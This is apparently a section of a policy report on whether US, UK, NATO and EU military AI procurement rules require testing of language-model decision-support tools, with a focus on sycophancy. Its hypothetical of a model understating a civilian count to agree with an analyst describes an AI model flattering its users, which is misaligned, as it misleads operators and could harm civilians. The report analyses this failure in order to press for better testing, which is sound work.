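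| U.S. Congress, section 1533 | Yes, on the department | Yes, but the duty to assess starts at 500 users | Yes, under a framework due in June 2027 | The Secretary, with no independent body specified | Not found |

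## What United States contract clauses and solicitations ask of suppliers

Suppliers have to meet the requirements of a directive or manual only when a solicitation or contract includes them. Since October 2026, Pentagon buyers have had standard wording for one requirement, that language models answer truthfully. The wording comes from a White House campaign against "woke AI", whose sponsors were worried about political slant, not software that flatters its users. It still appears to be the closest thing to a rule on sycophancy in published American contract language.

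### The guidance of October 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas.

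In December 2025, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It explains how to turn these principles into contract terms and requires agencies to include those terms in every new solicitation or order for a language model.

The Pentagon's guidance followed on 20 October 2026, in a memo from John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy office. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three attachments:

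- a template on which the office that needs the product selects what the supplier must disclose
- standard solicitation wording that tells bidders which documents to submit
- contract language for the statement of work, the part of a contract that describes what the supplier must deliver

Tenaglia calls compliance with the White House rules mandatory, but he lets each part of the department adapt the language to the context and risk of a purchase. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that officials can adjust the enforcement provisions as well as the paperwork. An Army office buying a targeting assistant could therefore ask for detailed evaluation results, while a Navy office buying the same model could ask for little more than the user guide.

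Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its guidance in May and the Pentagon in October, although either may have made other changes earlier. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it, so it may support the Pentagon's templates for less than 14 months.

### What suppliers have to disclose

M-26-04 sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must request the first for every language model and may add items from the second, depending on how they plan to use the model.

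| Level | What the agency requests |
|---|---|
| Minimum | An acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card (a summary of training, known risks and test scores); user guides; a way for users to report outputs that break the principles |
| Enhanced | Training steps that affect factual accuracy; system prompts (standing instructions to the model); content filters; the supplier's bias evaluations and methods; scores for bias, honesty and accuracy; tools for comparing outputs; changes made by resellers |

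MeriTalk describes much the same division in the Pentagon's guidance. Developers often publish their model cards and use policies, so at the minimum level the department might learn only what is already online.

The supplier does the testing at both levels. M-26-04 provides for suppliers to disclose evaluations "conducted by the vendor". It doesn't set a pass mark, oblige the agency to repeat the evaluations or require an independent tester. The officials making the purchase see the results, but M-26-04 doesn't oblige them to publish what they receive. Harper and MeriTalk report no test, threshold or independent tester in the Pentagon's attachments either. M-26-04 mainly requires suppliers to hand over information, as the title of a law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, indicates.

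Two items at the enhanced level come close to testing for sycophancy. The first is accuracy scores on "ambiguous versus straightforward questions". A question can be ambiguous without containing anyone's opinion, so a good score would not show that the model resists one. The second is an example of a bias evaluation, "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". The evaluator typically sends two requests that differ only in their political slant and compares the answers. The same method would test for sycophancy if the requests differed only in whether an analyst believes a building is empty or full.

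A buyer could request those results under M-26-04, which allows agencies to seek further information directly relevant to the principles. But a supplier that had never run such a test could truthfully reply that it had none.

Resellers complicate this further. When analysts use Claude inside Palantir's platform, the department's contract may be with Palantir, while Anthropic keeps the records of how it trained the model. Vought concedes that in such cases the available information depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. He also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights (the trained parameters), which Manual 5000.101 encourages testers to obtain for the systems it covers. The Pentagon's guidance extends compliance to subcontractors, which may help, but a developer with many other customers can decline the work.

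The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has a firmer rule on model changes than M-26-04, under which agencies need only consider asking for updated disclosures. The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026, the day before Tenaglia's memo. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), suppliers must give notice when a model changes, and they remain responsible even if they do not control the underlying model. With a change notice, a buyer would know when to repeat a sycophancy test, but the clause covers only GSA procurements. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) also lists "AI system performance" among the clause's subjects, though the clause's title refers only to safeguarding data.

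Congress has chosen a stronger legal instrument for security. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act orders the Pentagon to write an AI security framework into its procurement regulation, which would bind contractors generally. The framework covers threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that the model gives wrong answers. It would not cover sycophancy, which can arise without an attacker.

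### From a bad answer to a cancelled contract

Under the Pentagon's guidance, if an output appears to break the principles, the department sends the contractor a written notice, and the contractor has 15 business days to respond. If the output did break the principles, the contractor must take corrective action. M-26-04 tells agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract for default if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. A supplier in default can be liable for the extra cost of a replacement.

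The deadline of fifteen business days, or three weeks, is for a reply, not a repair. Under its AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release, so the supplier might replace the model before the two sides agree on what went wrong with it.

The procedure also depends on someone noticing the bad answer. M-26-04 requires agencies to give users a way to report violations, which works when an answer surprises them. An analyst who believes a site is empty, tells the tool so, and receives an estimate of two civilians has no reason to report it. User reports will therefore tend to miss sycophancy, because users who receive sycophantic answers already agree with them.

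### Whether "truth-seeking" covers sycophancy

An analyst who writes that a building looks empty to her and asks how many civilians are inside is asking for factual information. If the evidence supports eight and the model answers two because of her remark, the answer is not truthful. The truth-seeking principle has no exception for requests that contain an opinion. Her belief also conflicts with the imagery, so the model arguably faces contradictory information and should at least acknowledge uncertainty. M-26-04 expects the principle to matter in operational work. For example, it considers truth-seeking likely to be more relevant than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

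A breach is hard to prove because one false answer shows only that the model made an error, perhaps by misreading the image. Only a sycophancy test could show that the analyst's remark caused the error, and M-26-04 does not require anyone to run one.

The supplier could also point out that an experienced analyst's opinion is itself evidence, so it is not obviously untruthful for a model to give it some weight. Unless the contract says how far an analyst's opinion may move an estimate, the two sides could disagree in good faith. A model can also easily meet the duty to acknowledge uncertainty by adding that the imagery is incomplete, while still returning two, the number the analyst expected.

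The clause seems to prohibit sycophancy about facts, and a government lawyer who already had proof of it could use the clause against a supplier. But the clause provides no way to produce that proof, and because nobody measures this fault, it poses little risk to suppliers.

The neutrality principle is even less help against sycophancy. Developers may not encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". This appears to allow a model to adopt a user's politics once the user brings them up. The exception concerns ideology and does not excuse a false civilian count, but it suggests that the principle is meant to address slant introduced by the developer rather than a model's tendency to agree with its user.

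The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy has a similar criterion, "model objectivity", which the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticises as undefined. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks in its *Tech leader* what objectivity would mean "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". His question is a good reason to doubt any score for objectivity, because the department may never learn what an adversary intended.

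They have less force against a sycophancy test, which does not require the tester to know the right answer. Targeting priorities are harder to test this way, because a commander is entitled to set them and a model that reorders its list to follow his orders is working as intended.

In November, Lyskawa (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360 that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and that the language could deter smaller, nontraditional contractors. Both effects seem plausible given how much of the wording officials can tailor. A large AI company can assign staff to answer notices, while a ten-person firm that builds on someone else's model may not know what evidence would satisfy the buyer. If the solicitation named a test, that firm would at least know what it has to prove.

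### National security systems

M-26-04 applies to the military departments but not to their national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. The statute it cites defines the term broadly, to include systems used for intelligence activities or for command and control of forces, and others critical to a military mission, except those for routine business functions such as payroll. The target-list tool would almost certainly count as a national security system, while an assistant for drafting unclassified staff emails probably would not.

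Some decision-support tools are hard to classify as routine or non-routine under the statute. It lists logistics among the routine functions, but *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts* (Jamison, 2026) describes two awards for a tool that would develop courses of action for supplying forces in large-scale combat, which is hardly routine.

It is unclear how the Pentagon's guidance treats the exemption. Neither Harper nor MeriTalk mentions it, and The Vanguard USA, a news site, notes that DefenseScoop's report leaves the question open. Tenaglia tells staff to apply the guidance to "applicable procurements", which would fit with keeping the exemption. The recipients include Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, which buy software for operations but also for office work. The most cautious reading is that the exemption still stands and that any part of the department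 may choose to use the clause anyway. The clause would then be optional for the tool that estimates civilian deaths from a strike, though it would be compulsory for the staff assistant.

Vought refers agencies to other policies for systems exempt from M-26-04, including Directive 3000.09. That directive excludes software that is not part of a weapon, and Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI. A language model in a targeting headquarters could therefore fall outside all three documents. The policy on national security systems that the White House ordered in June 2026 is the obvious place to close this gap.

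The gap matters more because of another term in the January strategy. *Governance as a "Blocker"* reports that the strategy mandates contract language allowing "any lawful use" of a model, and argues that this shifts responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. For example, if a developer has tested its model mainly on office work and the department uses it for targeting, the department has to find out whether it is suitable.

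### Mystic Depot

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly published a solicitation called Mystic Depot for tools that could do some of this testing. They asked for an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to an AI model, runs it through a set of tests and scores the results, and for methods of building the tests. Proposals were due by 24 March.

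The solicitation sets requirements for the benchmarks, the standard tasks on which the harness would score each model. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, lists several. Benchmarks must cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. They must identify the abilities that matter for a mission, break them down into measurable tasks and place the tasks in realistic scenarios. They must also be hard to game, have clear scoring rules and use open models as a baseline for comparison. Peck, a defence journalist, reports that DIU also requires the system to give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors".

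The harness would also run automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a model with hostile prompts to make it misbehave. Other tests simulate operational stress and failing networks. A test for sycophancy needs ordinary requests that contain a mistake, such as one from an analyst who is wrong about a building, rather than hostile prompts.

In the most ambitious part, DIU wants to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, to see whether the combined team achieves better results than either does separately. This would reveal products that score well in a laboratory but do not help the staff who use them, though it could not identify sycophancy as the cause.

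Suppose a targeting staff correctly judges whether buildings are occupied 80% of the time, and a tool working alone is right 92% of the time. The team will be right 80% of the time if the tool always changes its answer to match the staff's stated view, and also if the tool keeps its answer but the staff ignore it. The harness would produce the same scores for the staff, the tool and the team in both cases, although the first product needs a better model and the second needs better staff training or a clearer display.

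People sometimes override machines for no good reason. In an American research programme on air combat, expert test pilots often took over from the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo on military AI testing.

None of the tests that Peck and ExecutiveGov describe varies what the operator believes beforehand. The harness could easily accommodate a test that does, because its design is pluggable and it is meant to run the same evaluation on any supplier's model. The government would define the benchmarks, so it could add paired requests that differ in the operator's prior belief without a supplier's permission.

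Government evaluators would run the tests with a contractor's test harness and send the reports to "decision makers" in a form they can act on. It is unclear whether suppliers would see their own results, but showing them the secret test questions would make the benchmarks easy to game. The harness would also be a shared tool in the National Academies' sense, so someone other than its builder would need to check it before evaluators use it.

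The Mystic Depot solicitation is for the means of testing, and its terms apply only to companies that bid on it, so it does not oblige suppliers of decision-support tools to submit to testing. To require a Mystic Depot score from a supplier, a programme office would have to make it a condition of its own contract. DIU does not appear to have announced an award by early December 2026, though it may have made one without publicity.

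### Agent Network

Agent Network is the Pentagon project for using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, in battle management and decision support. It is one of several "pace-setting projects" in the January strategy. Each has a single leader and reports progress monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

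Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) adds that the under secretary receives monthly figures on how fast the projects deploy AI and complete operational cycles. These figures cover speed but not who tests the agents or who sees the results. Any testing commitments the Pentagon made when it announced its new battle-management tools in June 2026 would be separate. The under secretary's office also oversees developmental testing, so it is well placed to ask for test results alongside the monthly figures.

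### Testing by private firms

The Pentagon also pays companies to test AI. Scale AI, a data and AI company, began a pilot with the department in February 2024 to develop ways of evaluating models for military use. The Federation of American Scientists' memo calls such pilots a promising start but "too ad hoc and narrow". It recommends that the department lead the testing itself, starting before it awards a contract and continuing after deployment.

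Scale AI is also developing AI tools with the department, Anduril and Microsoft for American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Its testing could be independent only when it evaluates another company's model. Nothing in the memo indicates that Scale AI has evaluated its own work, but a buyer would want the contract to prohibit it.

The pilot's independence also depends on its client, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes and buys AI. If that office is delivering the product under test, the arrangement resembles the National Academies' modified form and would not count as independent validation. The office presumably sees the test results. The memo proposes a central repository where the department would collect benchmark results and track models over time, which suggests that other buyers cannot easily look up the results now.

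The memo's suggested benchmarks include accuracy on satellite images, compliance with rules of engagement, performance under stress and resistance to manipulated data. It also recommends measuring users' trust and confidence in the models. A sycophantic tool might do well on that measure, as it might under the operational testing manual. The memo argues for far more testing than the department does now, but its list does not include a test that varies the operator's opinion.

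The Army has a similar arrangement with Striveworks, a Texas software company. The company announced in a press release that the Army had chosen it to test and evaluate AI models under a small-business research award. Striveworks promises commanders "objective, data-driven signals" for choosing between models. The results would therefore reach the people who use the tools, possibly in real time, which is an advantage over a report filed with a contracting office. But Striveworks' platform already supports the Army's new command-and-control system, so the company both supplies and tests military AI. It also uses language models to speed up the testing. An evaluator model may be biased towards agreeable answers and could then give a sycophantic product a good score.

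Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to how quickly the Pentagon awarded four contracts for commercial frontier models. In comments that the institute republished, she argued that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational test office. In her view, an independent assessment of suppliers' claims "has always been an existing core requirement" of military and safety-critical systems.

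This may well describe long practice with aircraft and missiles, but the same practice is hard to find in the published rules for language models, because Manual 5000.101 leaves them out and M-26-04 accepts the supplier's own evaluations. Khlaaf also cites an incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after the company changed its system prompt. M-26-04 allows an agency to ask for system prompts, but only at the enhanced level, and a prompt disclosed before the award would not reveal a later change.

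## What British, NATO and European requirements say

Most of Britain's requirements for military AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal policy document known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. It covers everything from personnel software to weapons, and its examples include object detection in surveillance imagery, "Course of Action (COA) development" and logistics planning. It also counts large language models as AI. JSP 936 therefore applies to the whole target-list tool, including the part that answers the analyst's questions, a part the American testing manual does not cover.

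Some software is exempt, including open search engines, predictive text on phones, and office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the output carries little risk. Someone has to judge that risk first, and an officer who asks an office assistant to summarise intelligence reports may not do so. A footnote leaves users responsible for checking the output of exempt software. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry similarly leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information in policy papers.

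### What is compulsory in JSP 936

JSP 936 binds the ministry's own staff at every stage, from first concept to disposal, and reaches suppliers through their contracts. As in NASA's standard, one word separates duty from advice. "Must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice. The Ministry of Defence requires project teams to:

- define performance targets and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure
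- produce separate data for training, testing and verification
- verify and validate the AI across its operational design domain (the conditions it is meant to work in), including realistic edge cases
- demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside that domain
- test both old and new behaviour whenever the AI changes
- monitor performance in service "at an appropriate rate"

For decision-support tools built on language models, this is firmer than anything yet in force in the American texts. It sets no error rate or pass mark, which is defensible in a document that covers both personnel software and weapons, but it leaves each programme to decide how many wrong counts of civilians it can accept.

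Two passages loosen these duties. The cover note describes JSP 936 as "the aiming point or ideal end state". Under it, teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A section on tailoring allows for AI that will never meet some of the requirements, but the team must then assess and manage the extra risk, which still counts towards the project's overall rating. Unlike NASA's rule, the tailoring section does not specify who can grant a waiver.

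The ministry undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which suggests a review around November 2026, but no newer version appears to have been published by early December. A second part contains guidance and a toolkit for assessing ethical risk but is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated web page for a set of AI ethics cards that the ministry's research laboratory helped to create. Test methods would naturally belong in this second part, so it could include a sycophancy test without outsiders knowing.

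### Who signs off the risk

Every use of AI must have one of five ethical risk ratings, and the rating determines who approves it.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation running the project, such as the Army |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |

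The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. For a decision-support tool, one of those safeguards is usually the analyst who reviews the output. Sycophancy weakens this safeguard, so a team that has never tested for it may overestimate how much the review reduces the risk, and the Army may then accept a risk that should have been referred to a minister.

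JSP 936 also singles out "AI in kinetic effects" for special attention but does not define the phrase. A target list leads to strikes but does not carry them out, so a programme could argue that a tool producing one is covered or that it isn't. This question matters less than what counts as a weapon under Directive 3000.09, because JSP 936 requires testing whether or not the tool is covered by the phrase.

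Each part of the Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and report every year on its ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the first statements, lists 17 organisations with such an officer. The officers' job is to ensure that somebody else has a process, and the report explains that they do not act as "developers, testers, or certifiers" of AI. The ministry describes its implementation as at a formative stage and identifies the supply of qualified staff as the biggest challenge across all the statements. Because the statements are the organisations' own accounts, the admission of a staff shortage is more persuasive than the report's praise for progress.

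### Evidence from suppliers, and who checks it

JSP 936 comes closest to independent testing in its rules on data. The Ministry of Defence says verification data are reserved for a separate team, which uses them to check the model independently of its developers. This resembles the use of hidden test data in the American manual. But JSP 936 does not specify who employs this team or controls its budget, so the team could still report to the programme that needs the product to pass.

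Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager and an "Independent Ethics Assurance mechanism". The ethics manager may already hold a safety or quality post in the same organisation, if they can show enough independence. This advice concerns ethics more than performance, and it does not amount to a requirement for independent validation.

Buyers must require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver a product reliable enough for its use. If the product includes third-party software, the supplier must also provide "compelling arguments" that this software does not undermine confidence in the result. A British firm that builds a planning assistant on an American language model would have to make that argument without having observed the model's training. The Ministry of Defence's report on the senior officers describes assurance as gathering evidence and structuring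 it into a logical argument, which gives a buyer grounds to reject an argument unsupported by test results. The provision on access is weaker, saying only that contracts "should consider" access to the supplier's data, algorithms and models.

Where AI complements or replaces human decision-making, JSP 936 suggests that it may be appropriate to show that the AI performs at least as well overall as what came before. A sycophantic tool could meet that standard. If operators state their opinions during the trial, a tool that always agrees with them has *s* = 1 in the formula used earlier, *a* + *s*(*p* − *a*), so its accuracy is *p*, the same as theirs, even though it adds no information.

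### Bias, advice and the analyst's opinion

JSP 936 does not use the word "sycophancy" in any form, or the terms "confirmation bias" or "automation bias". It does require an analysis of data, algorithms and models for "unwanted bias" that may lead to unintentional harm. A tester could fairly count a tendency to agree with the user as such a bias, and the team would then have to monitor and mitigate it. However, the Ministry of Defence describes bias as coming from skewed data or the designers' prejudices and leading to unfair treatment of groups, so a team that had checked its training data for skew could reasonably believe it had complied.

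The ministry also recognises that language models may mislead operators into poor decisions by producing believable but incorrect outputs. Where a tool gives "advice", teams should identify other sources of the same information, to understand how far the tool influences the operator. In JSP 936, the ministry does not ask teams to measure sycophancy, where the operator influences the tool. A second source would still help an analyst who consulted it, because the imagery shows eight civilians regardless of what she typed into the request.

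For important or risky decisions, JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, that a subject matter expert make additional checks on the output. These checks work best if the expert does not know what the analyst expected, and an expert from the same team may already share that expectation.

Teams must also analyse how people and AI divide the work, partly to understand how humans prevent AI bias. This requirement treats the human as correcting the machine, but in sycophancy the error comes from the human. JSP 936 also encourages teams to consider joint training in which people and AI learn from each other's behaviour. A tool that learns which answers its analysts accept could learn to agree with them. Where people and AI train this way, the ministry requires case-by-case assurance of the team's overall behaviour, which would be a good opportunity to check for sycophancy.

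The duty to validate on realistic edge cases is the most promising basis for a sycophancy test, since an analyst who is wrong about a building is a realistic case. The ministry also advises that risk analyses include the "reasonably predictable behaviours" of whatever the AI interacts with, and analysts predictably mention what they expect to find. If a programme included mistaken analysts in its description of the operational design domain, existing rules would require it to test how the tool responds to them, but someone on the programme would have to think of including them.

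### From requirement to acceptance test

British programmes can set out the steps between a written requirement and an accepted product in an integrated test, evaluation and acceptance plan. Defence Equipment & Support's *Integrated Test, Evaluation and Acceptance Plan (ITEAP)* (2023) is a published example from the agency that buys equipment for the armed forces. It concerns a simulator for training naval commanders and their staffs, which is not an AI decision-support tool, so it is useful here only for the procedure:

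1. Users write down what they need in a user requirements document.
2. Officials turn this into system requirements and give each one a category of verification, such as the type of test it will need.
3. The supplier links every requirement to a method, a result and the evidence for it.
4. At each milestone, whoever is responsible submits the evidence to an acceptance authority, which records the milestone as not met, under review or achieved.
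5. A senior responsible officer makes the final decision to accept the system.

The burden of proof is on the supplier. The plan does not bind the supplier, but Defence Equipment & Support calls it the "Mark Scheme" for the procurement. The supplier should be prepared to support independent acceptance testing "if required", so independent testing is optional for the buyer. The test manager belongs to the team that delivers the simulator, but a user representative carries out the validation.

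Two of the plan's rules would cause problems if an AI programme copied them. After signing the contract, the buyer cannot assess the supplier against new or changed system requirements unless the supplier agrees. If officials learned about sycophancy only after signing, they could not fail a product for it without that agreement. The plan also ends when the system reaches full operating capability, and does not cover later modifications. That may be tolerable for a simulator, but a language model could change several times in its first year of service, and JSP 936 requires a new round of testing each time.

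### ASGARD

ASGARD is the British Army's programme for finding and striking targets faster and at greater distances. A May 2025 Ministry of Defence notice, *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAfD) Open Framework*, presents a new purchasing framework as the main way to deliver the programme. Under a framework, the buyer first approves a group of suppliers and then orders particular pieces of work from them. The ministry's tender notice, *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025), divides the work into lots and limits each supplier to two.

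The ministry named 26 companies in January 2026, including Anduril, Helsing, QinetiQ and Deloitte, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). Their four-year contracts cover the "Decide" element of the ministry's "Sense-Decide-Effect" cycle. This is decision support as this report uses the term, although the headline refers to targeting systems. Critics told the magazine that faster targeting decisions will inevitably lead to more civilian casualties.

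It is unclear which tests these suppliers have to pass. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the framework is worth £900 million and that half the suppliers are small or medium-sized British firms, but it describes no testing terms. JSP 936 applies to the officials who run the purchases, whatever the contracts contain. However, CSIS finds that the JSP 936 duties to monitor performance and to assure modified models have not yet become concrete contract terms. This finding covers British defence contracting as a whole, and individual ASGARD orders may include such terms. An order for data storage would also need different tests from an order for software that ranks targets.

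Time is also short, because since April 2026 a fast lane for software and AI has aimed to award contracts within three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years. CSIS adds that the ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property date from a time of patents and technical drawings and do not cover training data or model weights. Without rights to the data and weights, a buyer may discover that a product gives way to its users but be unable to find out why.

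### The AI Model Arena and the shortage of independent testers

The Ministry of Defence has begun to compare suppliers' models itself. Its *Launching the AI Model Arena* announces a pilot platform, run by the Defence AI Centre and developed with the British company Advai, that can assess up to 100 models at once. The platform scores models' performance, reliability, robustness and security against requirements that draw on JSP 936. It grew out of work for the Royal Navy in which the ministry tested several suppliers' models side by side.

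This gives buyers results from outside the suppliers' own laboratories. However, the arena only sorts candidates, and the ministry expects more comprehensive testing before deployment. Sycophancy is not one of the four announced categories, though it could be tested under robustness. Suppliers also receive feedback to help them improve their models, which is useful as long as the arena keeps changing its questions. CSIS notes that the arena is not yet permanent and has no defined way to feed its results into monitoring after deployment.

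CSIS also says outside assessors are hard to find because the civilian market for AI assurance, though growing quickly with government funding, is not yet geared to defence. Within the ministry, the procurement function has never had the resources for the technical expertise needed to evaluate AI, and assurance staff may struggle to keep up as purchases grow. CSIS recommends that the Defence AI Centre publish the minimum evidence needed at each of JSP 936's five risk levels, because an assessor certifying a targeting tool would currently have to guess how much is enough.

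CSIS also proposes that the ministry buy testing directly from accredited third parties, under contracts separate from those for the AI. Whether this produced independent validation would depend on who directed the assessor. If the office delivering the tool chose and paid the assessor, this would again be the National Academies' modified form of independent validation. CSIS proposes that the ministry's commercial function set up the contracts and the Defence AI Centre specify the work, which is better, provided that neither is also delivering the tool.

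War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) urges the new British government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency. On paper, the ministry's staff must already carry out testing. Transparency would probably change more, because outsiders currently cannot tell which compulsory tests a programme has run and which it has dropped by tailoring the requirements.

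### NATO

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and the Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with them. Under the reliability principle, allies commit to testing and assuring AI applications throughout their life cycle, including through NATO or national certification procedures. Under the bias mitigation principle, they commit to minimising unintended bias. These are political commitments by governments and do not specify which tests a supplier bidding for a contract should run.

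A certification standard would be more specific. In November 2024 the ministry reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing one for responsible AI, and that the outcome would inform later versions of JSP 936. It is unclear whether the board has finished. A shared certificate could spare allies from repeating each other's tests, but they would need to know which tests it covered. Language models may also respond differently to officers writing in Dutch than to officers writing in English, so one army's sycophancy results might not hold for another.

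### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This duty can cover civilian recruitment software but not a military targeting tool. Even where the duty applies, a supplier could meet it without testing for sycophancy, which is when a system produces answers that agree too readily with its users.

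If a developer also sells a general-purpose model on the civilian market, the Act still applies to the model there. A defence ministry that buys the same model may benefit from documentation the developer already had to write, but the Act does not give the ministry a right to have the model tested under military conditions.

CSIS reports that in 2025 the European Defence Agency, which supports cooperation between EU defence ministries, observed that military AI needs new model versions faster than a full qualification cycle allows. It said new approaches are needed to formalise the trade-off between safety and operational tempo. CSIS suggests a quicker qualification route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data within the same operational domain, and a full cycle for material changes.

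That division makes sense for many faults but is risky for sycophancy, which can arise from the way people rate a model's answers. A routine update that included new user ratings could make the model more agreeable without changing its architecture or purpose. A quicker route would be safer if it kept a short automated check for sycophancy.

### The SIPRI study

Goussac and Boulanin studied how states apply commitments like these when buying AI. They held interviews and a workshop, reviewed public statements, policy documents and research, and used Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom as case studies of faster procurement. Their study excludes logistics and personnel software, which JSP 936 includes. They found states working more closely with suppliers, buying in repeated small steps and trying new ways to gain assurance that AI is lawful, safe and reliable.

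The British documents illustrate why Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states carry out their commitments on responsible AI. Only the first part of JSP 936 is public, and the ministry's report on the first year of implementation contains no test results. Some of the officials the researchers consulted may have known of tests but been unable to discuss them.

They want governments to publish confidence thresholds and documentation requirements as well as error rates and testing protocols. Suppliers could then design for these from the start, and small firms new to defence would spend less time guessing what a ministry wants. For sycophancy, an error rate alone would achieve little, since a supplier could truthfully advertise its rate on neutral questions, where the operator gives no opinion. A published protocol would specify whether the test questions include an operator's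 opinion. The ministry could publish the method and still keep the questions secret.

### The five questions outside the United States

"Not found" again means not found in the public text.

| Text | Binding? | Covers decision support? | Requires testing? | By whom? | Sycophancy test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Yes, on the ministry's staff, with room for tailoring | Yes, including language models | Yes, before use and after each update | A verification team separate from the developers, but possibly within the programme | Not found; the second part is not public |
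| Ministry of Defence, AI Model Arena | No, it is a pilot | Yes, models for defence uses | It offers early testing and does not replace later tests | The Defence AI Centre, with Advai | Not among the four announced categories |
| NATO principles | Only as a political commitment | Yes | Yes, in general terms | NATO or national certification procedures | Not found |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but not for exclusively military AI | Civilian systems only | Yes, for high-risk civilian systems | Mainly the supplier | Not found |

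## What audits and accident inquiries found

Programme offices seldom publish test results for military software, so evidence of whether they follow rules like these comes mainly from auditors, researchers who study the paperwork and accident investigators. The most recent American audit found that the Pentagon had left many of its plans for trustworthy AI unfinished and most of the related jobs unfilled.

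### Ten use cases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The deputy secretary set out the approach's six tenets in a May 2021 memo. A 2022 plan, known as the Pathway, divides the work into 64 lines of effort and assigns them to offices across the department.

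The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, though people who build AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, and each reported on one specific use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The uses included target recognition, surveillance processing and tools for tactical decisions, so at least some involved decision-support systems. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven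 Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO's case summaries are current to March 2026.

| What GAO counted | Result | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | Mid-2025 |
| Respondents whose requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 | Mid-2025 |
| Respondents who did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 | Mid-2025 |
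| Components that had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 of 10 | Mid-2025 |
| Responsible AI posts filled | 3 of 10 | February 2026 |
| Lines of effort still incomplete | 29 of 64 | April 2026 |

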